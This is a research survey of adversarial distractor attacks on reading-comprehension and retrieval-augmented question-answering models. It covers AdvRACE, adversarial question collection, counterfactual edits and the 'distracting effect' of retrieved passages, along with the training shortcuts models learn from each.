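Unlike SQuAD's answers, the options don't have to appear in the passage. In one story, a girl learns a letter's news from signs on the envelope, then hands the letter back to the mailman and says she can't afford the postage. The question asks why she returned it, and one wrong option is that she had no money. Examiners also call wrong options distractors, and this one misleads as an inserted sentence does, by matching the passage without answering the question.

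### The four attacks

The examples below come from a story in which Everett meets a town councillor. The question is "Everett was trying to persuade Mr. Hanson to _" and the answer is "provide money for a skateboard park".

| Attack | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentences | The passage gains two false sentences. | "Zimmerman was trying to dissuade Mr. Morrison to build an art centre for children." |
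| Swapped letters | Keywords in the question and passage are misspelt. | "perusade" for "persuade" |
| Extracted options | Phrases from the passage replace the three wrong options. | "build the ramps" |
| Generated options | Machine-written phrases replace the three wrong options. | "buy the old school" |

The first attack adapts AddSent. A program alters the question in much the same way, adding "not" if it finds nothing else to change. It then attaches one of the question's own wrong options, where AddSent would use a fake answer, and inserts the result at a random point in the passage. It does this twice with different wrong options, so two of the three wrong options appear word for word in the passage, each beside wording taken from the question.

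One attack swaps neighbouring letters inside longer keywords, changing about 7% of the words. It adds no rival answer, so it doesn't create a distractor.

To extract options, the researchers pasted correct answers into the training passages and trained the language model ALBERT to find them. They then ran it on test passages without the pasted answer, so it returned the phrases that looked most like one. They kept three that overlapped little with each other or with the correct answer. To generate options, they trained another language model, UniLM, on wrong options from the exams. It wrote 50 candidates for each question, and they chose three that differed enough from one another.

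### The paraphrases that failed

The researchers checked label validity by giving annotators 50 questions from each altered set and an extra option, "unanswerable". The annotators found at most one unanswerable question in each of the four samples.

A fifth attack, which used a program to paraphrase the passage's sentences, failed this check. The annotators judged 15 of the 50 questions unanswerable. The paraphrasing had removed key information in 13 of them, and the text made no sense in the other two. The researchers therefore left paraphrases out of the benchmark.

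The paraphrases lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 83.7% to 72.3%, but unanswerable questions could account for the whole drop. If the model kept its full accuracy on the 70% of questions that were still answerable and guessed on the rest, it would score about 66%. Without the check, the drop would have looked like a successful attack. The researchers also tried paraphrasing into other sentence structures, which made the syntax more varied but left even fewer valid questions. These results make it more likely that unanswerable questions also lowered scores on Maharana and Bansal's automatic paraphrases.

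The option attacks passed the check, but some of their published examples are doubtful. One passage argues that teenagers should be allowed to work and quotes the author's father on the benefits of having a job. The question asks what the father advised. The official answer is "earn money to get what he wants", and the model was marked wrong for choosing the extracted option "work". Each set had only 50 questions, so one failure is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in ten.

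Newer language models have the same difficulty. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used model judges to compare the exam benchmark MMLU with MMLU-Pro, which adds wrong options written by a language model. The judges flagged 10% of MMLU questions and 22% of MMLU-Pro questions for having more than one correct option. In one flagged question, the answer is "zero" and a supposedly wrong option is "does not change".

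### Training on one attack and testing on the others

For each attack, the researchers altered a random quarter of RACE's training questions, added the altered questions to the original training set and trained RoBERTa-large on the result. For the mixture, they added all four altered quarters, which doubled the training set. The table gives accuracy in percent, with one column per training set.

| Test set | RACE alone | + inserted sentences | + swapped letters | + extracted options | + generated options | + all four |
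|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 83.7 | 82.1 | 81.5 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Inserted sentences | 62.3 | 88.0 | 57.8 | 76.2 | 65.6 | 88.0 |
| Swapped letters | 69.4 | 67.5 | 74.1 | 66.4 | 67.2 | 75.4 |
| Extracted options | 48.8 | 47.0 | 44.9 | 89.4 | 60.3 | 89.9 |
| Generated options | 68.9 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 73.3 | 86.5 | 87.8 |
| Mean of the five test sets | 66.6 | 70.2 | 65.1 | 77.1 | 72.1 | 84.4 |

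Training on a single attack raised accuracy on that attack by an average of 22 points. Accuracy on the attacks missing from the training data rose by an average of one point, but it fell in eight of the twelve cases.

The four gains all came from training on altered options. Training on extracted options helped against generated ones and vice versa, by 11.5 points in one direction and 4.4 in the other. Training on extracted options also raised accuracy on inserted sentences by 13.9 points. The researchers suggest that this training made the model rely less on matching text. The model could also have learned to treat a match as a sign that an option is wrong. Extracted options are copied from the passage and are always wrong, and the inserted sentences put wrong options into the passage word for word. A model that rejected any option it found in the passage would resist both attacks.

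Training on inserted sentences did not help against extracted options, where accuracy fell by 1.8 points. The model had probably learned a narrower rule than "reject any option the passage repeats", because the repeated option in its training data always came with words from the question. Extracted options usually lack those words.

The mixture raised the average over the original and attacked sets from 66.6 to 84.4, while clean accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Every attack in the test was also in the mixture, so these figures don't show whether the mixture protected against attacks it didn't include.

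The mixture's average doesn't show that the model learned a general rule. A system could recognise each attack and send the question to the model trained on it, while sending unaltered questions to the original model. That system would average 84.3, almost exactly the mixture's score. A model that learned a separate exception for each attack could therefore have produced the last column. The mixture also contained four times as many altered questions as any single-attack set, so its small gains over the single-attack models might come from the extra data.

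### The diagnostic test

After training on the mixture, the model scored higher on three of the attacks than on the original questions. For example, it answered 88.0% of questions correctly with false sentences in the passage and 81.0% without them. False sentences shouldn't make a question easier, so the researchers suspected the model was using a pattern in how they had made the sentences.

To find out, they inserted a sentence into the passage that combines the question with its correct answer. For the story above, the sentence is "Everett was trying to persuade Mr. Hanson to provide money for a skateboard park." The label stays valid, and the passage now states the answer.

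| RoBERTa-large, training | False sentences inserted | True sentence inserted |
|---|---|---|
| RACE alone | 62.3 | 95.8 |
| With inserted sentences | 88.0 | 19.7 |
| With all four attacks | 88.0 | 11.3 |

The original model used the sentence, as a reader would, and scored 12 points above its clean accuracy. Calculating the score each possible rule would produce helps show what the other two models had learned.

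A model that compared the sentence's claim with the question would find that they agree and would choose the right option. It should do at least as well as it did without the sentence.

A model that had learned to skip question-like sentences would miss the hint. The rest of the passage is unchanged and still supports the answer, so accuracy should stay near 82% for the first model and 81% for the second. If the sentence confused the model into guessing, accuracy would be about 25%.

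Both scores are below 25%, so the models must have used the sentence to avoid the correct option. A model that always ruled out the option in a question-like sentence would score zero. The model trained on inserted sentences missed at least 76% of the questions it answered correctly in their clean form, and the mixture-trained model missed at least 86%.

This rule arose because the program ended every sentence it inserted with a wrong option. The model could reject that option without checking whether the sentence was about Everett or Zimmerman, or whether anyone was persuading or dissuading. Each altered passage had two such sentences, so the rule eliminated two of the three wrong options and left only two options to choose between, which is also why the false sentences made the questions easier.

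Random placement and varied wording didn't prevent the shortcut, because neither changed the relation between the sentence and the options. Adding the other three attacks may have strengthened it, since extracted options gave the model more examples where an option copied from the passage was wrong. The eight-point difference between the two models could also be partly chance, because each has only one reported score. But the mixture clearly didn't correct the shortcut, even though it produced the best average in the previous table.

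### Is the true sentence too strange?

One could object that nobody writes passages by joining a question to its answer. For the question "Why did Tommy's parents send him to a catholic school?", the inserted text is the question followed by the phrase that answers it. The models may have learned only to distrust odd text, which would do little harm in ordinary reading.

However, the original model had never trained on such insertions and still scored 95.8, so their oddness doesn't make them hard to use. A model that distrusted odd text would ignore the insertion and answer from the rest of the passage, which wouldn't explain a score below chance.

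Many of the sentences read naturally. *EQG-RACE* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) classified 2,640 of RACE's 4,934 test questions as sentences with a gap, like the one about Everett. Adding the answer to these usually gives an ordinary statement. If the diagnostic set has the same proportion, and every correct answer fell on one of these questions, the model trained on inserted sentences would still have answered at most 37% of them correctly, and the mixture-trained model at most 21%. So the models also failed on sentences that read naturally.

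The objection does limit what the result shows about everyday use. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.6 points after training on inserted sentences and 2.7 after training on the mixture, so the rule seldom causes errors on RACE passages. Exam writers usually avoid repeating the question's wording next to the answer. In a sample of RACE questions that crowdworkers labeled for Lai and colleagues, word matching was enough to answer 15.8%, compared with 39.8% in an earlier sample from SQuAD. The rule would probably cause more errors on encyclopedia articles or other text that states its answers plainly.

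The result also doesn't apply directly to AddSentDiverse, because the shortcut would hurt a model's performance more on SQuAD's original questions than on RACE's. Adding true sentences that resemble the question to the AdvRACE training data might have prevented the shortcut, but the researchers left better defences to future work.

### Answering from the options alone

The true-sentence test can't reveal shortcuts in the option attacks, which leave the passage unchanged. For these, the researchers trained and tested RoBERTa on the four options alone. Si, Wang and colleagues had earlier trained BERT on the options alone but tested it with the passage and question included (*What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, 2019). BERT scored 41.9% on RACE's middle-school questions and 45.3% on its high-school questions. Always choosing the longest option scored about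 29%.

| Options | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|
| Original | 39.8 |
| Extracted | 73.8 |
| Generated | 83.7 |
| Guessing | 25.0 |

The original options already reveal something about which answer is correct, but the altered ones reveal far more. In both altered sets, a teacher wrote the correct answer and a program produced the three wrong options. Extracted options are often fragments, such as the single word "provide" in the Everett question. Generated options are more fluent, but they were even easier to tell apart from the correct answer.

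The RoBERTa model trained on RACE plus generated options, given the passage and question, scored 86.5% on that attack. That is only 2.8 points more than the options-only model, but the comparison is rough because the two had different training data. Programs' wording may also differ from teachers' in the same way for both kinds of altered option, which would help explain why training on one kind helped against the other.

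An options-only score shows that a cue exists, but a model that can read the passage might not use it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about its own options-only results, and also reports the same weakness in newer machine-written options. A classifier that saw only the options scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. The AdvRACE results are at least indirect evidence that the models used the cue. After training on either kind of altered option, RoBERTa scored higher on that attack than on the original questions, although the passages, questions and correct answers were the same. Before training, both attacks had made the questions harder.

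Success without the question doesn't always come from a shallow cue, either. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve language models only the answer options. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of a set of school science questions correctly. In their written reasoning, several models often tried to reconstruct the missing question, which takes real knowledge. This explanation fits AdvRACE less well, because its answers depend on a passage. Even a model that guessed the question about Everett couldn't know what he wanted from Mr. Hanson without the passage.

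Another experiment on RACE avoided the difference in authorship. Lin, Zou and Ding (2021), in *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*, searched options from unrelated RACE questions for ones that models chose regardless of the passage. Replacing one wrong option with "A, B and C" lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 84.6% to 29.7%. They then trained smaller models on questions that each had a fifth option, drawn at random from the 400 most misleading ones. RoBERTa-base's accuracy under the same attack rose from 16.6% to 72.5%, and its clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

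The training also made the models less susceptible to 600 misleading options they had not trained on, so they had not just memorised the 400. All of these options came from the same exams as the correct answers, so the models couldn't identify them by machine-like wording. But the options were all of one type, and the models could reject them as irrelevant, which is much easier than rejecting a plausible answer to the right question.

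## Variety written by people

The shortcuts in AddSent and AdvRACE came from programs that reused a position, a name or a kind of ending. People might produce fewer such patterns, since a writer who can attack a model in any way doesn't need to repeat a phrase. Crowdworkers wrote questions to fool a model in one large experiment, and in other work they edited texts so that the correct answer changed, but both kinds of writing had their own patterns.

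### Questions written to fool a model

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT-large, questions that would fool ELECTRA-large, or questions without a model to fool. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage. Everyone earned 75 cents per passage. Those trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question on which its F1 was below 40%, so they could double their pay. Because the groups were random, differences between their questions must come from the attack and not from the writers or passages.

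The attackers looked for questions to which the passage already contained a tempting wrong answer, rather than inserting distractors. Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *longhorns at DADC 2022*, give an example from a contest on the same kind of task. A passage divides dust belts around stars into wide ones, with radii over 50 astronomical units, and narrow ones, with radii of 20 to 30 units and "relatively sharp boundaries". The question asks how to classify a belt with a radius of 80 to 90 units and relatively sharp boundaries. The model answered "narrow". The official answer is "wide", but that is debatable because the passage associates sharp boundaries with narrow belts.

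Kaushik and colleagues kept the passages on which at least one question had fooled the model and built three training sets of equal size from them. The first contained only successful attacks, the second a random sample of all the attackers' questions, and the third ordinary questions. Each set had about 11,300 examples for the BERT attacks and 14,600 for the ELECTRA attacks. They trained the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set.

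They tested on three earlier datasets of questions that people had written to fool BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and on twelve datasets from MRQA, a 2019 competition on generalisation in question answering. The table shows the average EM over each group for models trained on data from the BERT attacks.

| Model | Training questions | Three adversarial sets | Twelve MRQA sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Successful attacks | 16.9 | 23.4 |
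| BERT | Random attacks | 19.5 | 30.2 |
| BERT | Ordinary | 17.7 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | Successful attacks | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| RoBERTa | Random attacks | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | Successful attacks | 20.6 | 29.5 |
| ELECTRA | Random attacks | 24.0 | 34.5 |
| ELECTRA | Ordinary | 20.6 | 35.9 |

Training on random attacks raised all three models' scores on the adversarial sets but lowered their scores on MRQA. RoBERTa gained nine points on the adversarial sets and lost 1.3 on MRQA. Without DROP, one of MRQA's twelve datasets, it would have lost 2.6. RoBERTa scored 38.1 on DROP after training on random attacks and 24.4 after training on ordinary questions. DROP's questions were also adversarial, and many require arithmetic.

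Training on successful attacks alone was worse than training on a random draw, for every model and on both groups of tests. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding. Bad labels may also have played a part. A question with a wrong or debatable answer makes the model appear to fail, so selecting the failures also selects bad labels, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

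Most of the drop in performance disappeared when Kaushik and colleagues added the new questions to 23,100 existing ones. RoBERTa scored 8.3 points higher on the adversarial sets when the added training questions were random attacks rather than ordinary questions, and only 0.7 points lower on MRQA. The benefit also depended on the model under attack. Training on random attacks against ELECTRA raised RoBERTa's adversarial average by 5.5 points but ELECTRA's by only half a point.

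### The questions that attackers stopped asking

The attackers wrote different kinds of questions from the ordinary group. In evaluation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions, 103 of the random attacks on BERT and 50 of the successful attacks began with "when". "Who" questions were also less common among the attacks (220, 182 and 159), while "what" questions were more common (416, 492 and 587). In samples of 100, 7 ordinary questions, 18 random attacks and 11 successful ones required numerical reasoning.

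Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at questions about dates and people, and that workers noticed this and switched to questions that were harder for it. A model trained on their questions therefore sees fewer examples of two of the most common kinds. Entity swaps and misleading numbers are designed to disrupt these same kinds of question, so the data may be a poor defence against those attacks. Writers who attacked ELECTRA also avoided dates but did not turn to numerical questions, so the kinds of question writers choose depend on the model's weaknesses.

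Experts also narrow their attacks deliberately. Kovatchev and colleagues, a team that included linguists and computer scientists, listed dozens of phenomena that might confuse a model, tested them, and used the most successful for their 100 contest questions. The model got 62% wrong. Their best strategies included choosing a passage with several entities of the right type, asking for numerical reasoning, and writing questions whose apparent meaning changes at the last word. This is a good way to find a model's weaknesses, but the resulting questions sample only what works against one model.

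Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, argued that one round of attacks is too few. If the model improves after every round, attacks on its old weaknesses stop working and the writers have to find new ones. The researchers ran twenty rounds of 550 examples on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). All the hypotheses were about the same ten paragraphs. They compared writing examples against an updated model, against a fixed model, and without a model.

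Training on ordinary examples gave the best results for the first four rounds. After twenty rounds, training on attacks against the updated model led to 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary examples, measured on a test set that researchers had written without a model. Accuracy with the attacks reached 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. The attacks were more varied than the ordinary examples and contained fewer clues to the label, but some clues remained. A classifier given only the hypothesis scored 69.7% on the attacks and 75.4% on the ordinary examples, while always choosing the more common label would score roughly 55% and 59%.

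The improvement was also limited to hypotheses about the ten paragraphs. On two datasets with other texts, every training set produced scores about the same as the starting model's. Wallace and colleagues' result is good evidence that long attacks cover a small area more thoroughly, but it doesn't overturn Kaushik and colleagues' finding about tests from other sources.

### Edits that change the answer

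Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers an existing question to edit, so that they don't keep writing the same few kinds of question. In a related method, people make the smallest edit that changes the correct answer, producing what researchers call counterfactually augmented data.

A distractor leaves the correct answer unchanged, whereas a label-changing edit turns a passage, question and answer (p, q, a) into (p′, q, a′), where a′ differs from a. In the lighthouse passage, the edit could be just changing "1874" to "1879" in the sentence about the builders. Training on distractors penalises a model for reacting to irrelevant text, and training on label-changing edits penalises it for overlooking details that determine the answer.

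Joshi and He studied two collections of such edits, one of inference examples from the SNLI dataset and one of yes-or-no questions about passages from the BoolQ dataset. They used linguistic rules to sort the edits into six types.

| Type | Example of an edit |
|---|---|
| Negation | Adding "not" to "A dog is fetching" |
| Quantifier | "many children" becomes "three children" |
| Word replacement | "swimming" becomes "running" |
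| Insertion | "the man" becomes "the tall man" |
| Deletion | "the lazy person" becomes "the person" |
| Phrase replacement | "saw" becomes "had just met" |

Only three types had enough inference examples for training. For each, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples and their 700 edited versions, then tested it on all six types. Their baseline was the same model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. They repeated the experiment with five different samples of the data. The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

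| Type in training | Same type, first sample | Other five types, first sample | Same type, five samples | Other five types, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | +4.5 | −4.7 | +6.8 | +2.5 |
| Insertion | +4.4 | −6.4 | +7.6 | −2.2 |
| Phrase replacement | −1.5 | +0.5 | +1.6 | +3.3 |

In the first sample, training on one type lowered accuracy on unseen types in 11 of 15 cases, and Joshi and He base their main argument on these results. Over five samples, however, accuracy rose in 11 of the 15 cases. They say that most of the trends persist, which is true of the larger gains on the type used in training but not of the harm from word replacement. All four losses over the five samples came from training on insertion. The worst was on negation, where accuracy fell by 14 points in the first sample and by 9 over the five. This is odd because a negation is often just an inserted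 "not", though the negation test had only 80 examples.

Transfer was better on BoolQ, where only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits. Accuracy on unseen edit types rose in ten of twelve cases. Negation was again the most isolated type. Training on negations raised accuracy on negations by ten points, while training on word or phrase replacement raised it by about two. In another inference experiment, where 10% of the 7,000 examples were edits, accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 points on any unseen type. Ordinary examples seem to offset the narrowness of the edits, as they did for Kaushik and colleagues' attacks.

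Joshi and He also found direct evidence that variety helps. They kept the training set at 1,400 examples while adding types of edit one at a time, and accuracy on inference examples from other sources rose. But collecting more edits did not keep adding variety, and beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary data gave better results than edited data. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), Huang and colleagues likewise found that edited data had no advantage over the same amount of ordinary data.

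### Features the editors left alone

Joshi and He attribute the losses to reliable features that no editor changed. Their linear model gives these features zero weight when it is trained on edited pairs, and it can be used to calculate the size of the losses.

The label *y* is +1 or −1, and each group of features equals *y* times a mean vector, plus noise. The reliable features have a mean of squared length 1, of which the edited features contribute *a* and the unedited ones 1 − *a*. The spurious features also have a mean of squared length 1, but at test time they carry no information about the label. The next table shows each model's weight on each group, as a multiple of the group's mean. The error is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the ideal model's.

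| Model | Edited features | Unedited reliable features | Spurious features | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on ordinary data | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Trained with edits | 1/(1 + a) | 0 | 0 | (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)) |

If the edited features carry a fifth of the reliable signal (a = 0.2), the error is 1/3, twice the error without edits. If they carry four-fifths, it is 1/18, a third of the error without edits. The two methods have equal error at a = 1/2. Joshi and He put this threshold at about 0.767, but their proof omits the covariance between edited and unedited features in the test data, and including it lowers the threshold to 1/2. The model assumes that every example has an edited version. If most of the data were ordinary, the unedited features would keep some of their correlation with the label, which fits the milder results in the larger experiments.

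Edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut. In SNLI, a hypothesis with a negation is usually a contradiction, and the edited examples made this imbalance worse, probably because adding "not" is an easy way to contradict something. Nobody told the writers to use "not", but it has the same role as a template's stock phrase. Joshi and He tested models on hypotheses that contain a negation but are not contradictions. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on edits.

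Work on sentiment classification also suggests that human editors share habits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), models trained on machine-written edits did better on most test sets from other sources than models trained on crowdworkers' edits. Training on the crowdworkers' edits worked better only when the test set also consisted of human edits.

Large language models can now write edits cheaply, but the results are mixed. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that training on edits written by language models lowered robustness on English inference examples but generally raised it on a topic-classification dataset. A language model needs instructions about what to change. *SALAD* (2025) uses a prompt that lists the word classes that most affect the label and, for inference, limits label changes to those between entailment and contradiction, excluding neutral. The model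 may leave anything outside those instructions unedited, as crowdworkers did.

### Combining edits with distractors

Training a model only on distractors or only on label-changing edits can teach it a shortcut that the other kind of example can expose. A model trained only on distractors can learn to ignore a certain kind of sentence, while one trained only on edits can learn to follow whatever has changed and so become easier to mislead with a distractor.

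Suppose the lighthouse passage contains the sentence "Along the same coast, builders finished the Marlow Lighthouse in 1869." If the question is about the Harrow Lighthouse, the sentence is a distractor and the answer is 1874. If "Harrow" is changed to "Marlow" in the question, the same sentence gives the answer, 1869. When both questions are in the training set, the model can't tell from the sentence's wording or position whether to trust it. It has to compare the sentence with the question, unless the altered questions have other features that identify them. Nobody has to list the cues that need balancing. This works because the suspicious sentence sometimes contains the answer, unlike the negated statements that Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh added as distractors, which never did.

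In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), one version of each training example adds a distractor to the evidence and keeps the label, while another removes necessary evidence and changes the label, for instance to "not enough information". A model could partly tell the versions apart by length, because only removing text changes the label. Switching the question avoids this because the passage stays the same.

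The best recent evidence for the combination comes from reward models, which score answers so that a language model can learn to give better ones. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make one quality, such as factual accuracy, better or worse. The reward model learned to prefer the better version. They then paired the same answers with an unrelated question, which neither answered, and labelled the pair a tie.

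If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ is the logistic function, the loss for a tie is

L_tie = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

This loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Training therefore penalises a reward model that favours long or well-formatted answers regardless of the question, even though the researchers never named length or formatting as a problem.

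With Gemma 2 9B, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, from 81.2% to 87.8%. It also did better than the comparison models on 21 of 23 kinds of altered text it had not trained on, including paraphrases and irrelevant additions. Every version with ties did better than the version with label-changing pairs alone. The size of these gains may not carry over to question answering, because the model ranked two answers rather than finding one in a passage. But unlike most of the experiments on distractors, this one tested alterations absent from training.

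## Hedged, negated and altered passages in retrieval systems

A search system supplies distractors without anyone having to write them. It ranks passages by how well they match the question, so high-ranked wrong passages tend to look like answers. For example, the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network in April 2005. A search for that date also returned a passage about a later English dub, which started on the same channel on September 29, 2007. Llama 3.2 3B gave the later date, although it was also given the right passage.

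In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) collected passages like this one, had a language model write four more types, and fine-tuned two models on a mixture. Average accuracy rose on most of their tests, but most of the gain came on questions whose passages didn't contain the answer. On ordinary search results, models trained on the mixture often did worse than models trained on that kind of result.

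### Measuring how distracting a passage is

To score a passage, Amiraz and colleagues show a model one question and one passage that doesn't answer it, and tell the model to reply NO-RESPONSE if the answer isn't there. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is

DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p),

where P is the probability that the model gives to that reply. If the model gives NO-RESPONSE a probability of 0.05, the distracting effect is 0.95. The calculation uses only the first token of the reply, so the model doesn't have to write anything. To keep the labels valid, the researchers discarded any passage that contained the correct answer or that a separate model judged to imply it.

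The measure counts every answer as a sign of distraction, even a correct one the model remembered from its training. Amiraz and colleagues reply that they use the score to rank passages for the same question, and that answering from memory should raise all of those scores about equally. However, they also call a passage "hard" if it scores above 0.8 and "weak" if it scores below 0.2, and an equal rise in scores can still move passages across these fixed thresholds. Most passages scored as highly distracting for Falcon 3 3B, one of their seven models, because it often didn't follow the instruction to abstain.

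The measure was otherwise reliable. The seven models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, largely agreed on which passages were distracting. Wrong passages also scored as more distracting the higher they ranked in the search results. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the first twenty results, made the wrong passages at the top even more distracting. Better search therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the wrong passages it still ranks highly are the most convincing ones.

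### Four written families

Some questions have no good distractors in the search index, so Amiraz and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write them. Each family of distractors had its own instructions with two worked examples, one of which always used the question "In which city would you find the Petronas Twin Towers?", whose answer is Kuala Lumpur.

| Family | What the passage does | Example for the Petronas question |
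|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Discusses the subject, then mentions a similar entity | A guide to buying tickets for the towers mentions a travel agency with offices in Rome. |
| Hypothetical | Gives a different answer that holds in an imagined or past situation | Planners once considered building the towers in Petaling Jaya, another Malaysian city. |
| Negation | Gives a wrong answer and denies it | Petaling Jaya has many attractions, although the towers are not there. |
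| Modal statement | Gives a wrong answer as a conjecture | A singer, who isn't sure, thinks the towers are in Petaling Jaya. |

The modal family is the closest of the four to the hedging templates in the ELECTRA study. It was also the most distracting written family on average, and related-topic passages were the least distracting. Reranked search results were more distracting than any of the four, and supplied the most distracting passage for about 52% of questions.

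The ranking of the written families gives limited information because the language model sometimes mixed them. One published modal passage names the wrong film as the one that featured the song "On the Road Again", but calls the belief "just a popular misconception", which makes it a negation. A published negation passage about the origin of "Roses are red" denies that Shakespeare, Byron or Chaucer wrote the rhyme, then states that the earliest romantic verses comparing flowers came from French poetry, particularly that of Pierre de Ronsard. Llama 3.1 8B answered Ronsard, so a plain assertion misled it, and the denials had no visible effect.

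### A distractor beside the right passage

To test whether a distracting effect measured on a passage alone persists when the model also has the right passage, Amiraz and colleagues added one weak or one hard distractor to the passage with the answer, using Natural Questions. They tried both passage orders and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy as the percentage of responses that contain the reference answer.

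| Model | Right passage alone | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor | Loss from the hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
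| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |

A hard distractor lowered every model's score by about 6 to 11 points, while a weak one lowered it by at most 5.4. The 3B models lost the most, but the 70B Llama lost nearly as much as the 8B version.

In long contexts, a small share of hard distractors causes much of the accuracy loss. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports that accuracy on Natural Questions with a 128K context was 87.0% with no hard distractors, 72.5% when a tenth of the distractors were hard, and 62.0% when all of them were. The first tenth therefore caused more than half of the total loss at 128K, but it caused no loss at 4K.

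### Fine-tuning on 800 questions

Amiraz and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions from Natural Questions. Each example paired a question and its correct answer with five shuffled passages, and the three training sets differed only in the passages. The retrieved set used the top five search results, and the reranked set used the top five after reranking. The hard mixture used passages from every search method and all four written families. Half of its examples combined a passage that contained the answer with the four most distracting passages. The other half used the five most distracting passages, none of which contained the answer.

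The tests used other questions from Natural Questions and three datasets not used in training: PopQA, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The test passages came from all three methods.

| Test set | Model | No fine-tuning | Retrieved set | Reranked set | Hard mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3B | 37.9 | 40.7 | 39.7 | 42.8 |
| Natural Questions | 8B | 40.3 | 46.9 | 47.0 | 49.4 |
| PopQA | 3B | 35.9 | 40.1 | 39.1 | 43.2 |
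| PopQA | 8B | 39.3 | 49.5 | 51.2 | 50.4 |
| TriviaQA | 3B | 67.8 | 67.6 | 64.7 | 74.5 |
| TriviaQA | 8B | 73.5 | 78.7 | 79.4 | 82.0 |
| WebQuestions | 3B | 41.9 | 42.1 | 41.3 | 49.7 |
| WebQuestions | 8B | 40.6 | 48.0 | 48.6 | 51.0 |

The hard mixture gave the best average in seven of the eight rows. On TriviaQA, the 3B model scored 74.5 after training on the hard mixture and 67.6 after training on the retrieved set. The gains were smaller for the 8B model, which had already learned more from ordinary search results.

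### Answers from memory

In half of the hard mixture, the passages don't contain the answer but the model still has to give it, so these examples train it to answer from memory. The same behaviour counts as a failure under the researchers' own measure, the distracting effect, which rises whenever a model replies with anything other than NO-RESPONSE. A model could therefore do very well on this training and score as more distractible.

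The other training sets probably contained far fewer examples of this kind. On ordinary search results for Natural Questions, the 3B model scored 54.9 before fine-tuning when a passage held the answer, 4.2 when none did, and 44.2 overall. These scores imply that about 21% of the items had no passage with the answer. The training questions came from the same dataset, so the retrieved set should have had a similar share, compared with 50% in the hard mixture. A fairer comparison would also remove the right passage from half of the retrieved set's examples.

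On TriviaQA, the 3B model's accuracy rose by 17.2 points when the answer was missing from the passages and by 2.9 points when it was present. Items without the answer made up about 28% of the test but produced about 70% of the 3B model's gain and all of the 8B model's gain. When the passages contained the answer, the 8B model scored 0.1 to 2.6 points lower on all four datasets after training on the hard mixture than after training on the retrieved set.

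### Results by type of test passage

The appendix to *The Distracting Effect* separates the test items by where their passages came from. The next table shows how much accuracy changed when the researchers trained on the hard mixture instead of the retrieved set.

| Test set and model | Ordinary search results, answer present | Ordinary search results, answer missing | Hard passages, answer present | Hard passages, answer missing |
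|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 3B | −6.0 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +9.5 |
| Natural Questions, 8B | −5.8 | +6.7 | +2.9 | +13.4 |
| PopQA, 3B | −2.5 | +1.7 | +7.2 | +8.8 |
| PopQA, 8B | −3.4 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| TriviaQA, 3B | +1.4 | +12.0 | +6.1 | +18.1 |
| TriviaQA, 8B | −1.7 | +11.9 | +3.0 | +12.3 |

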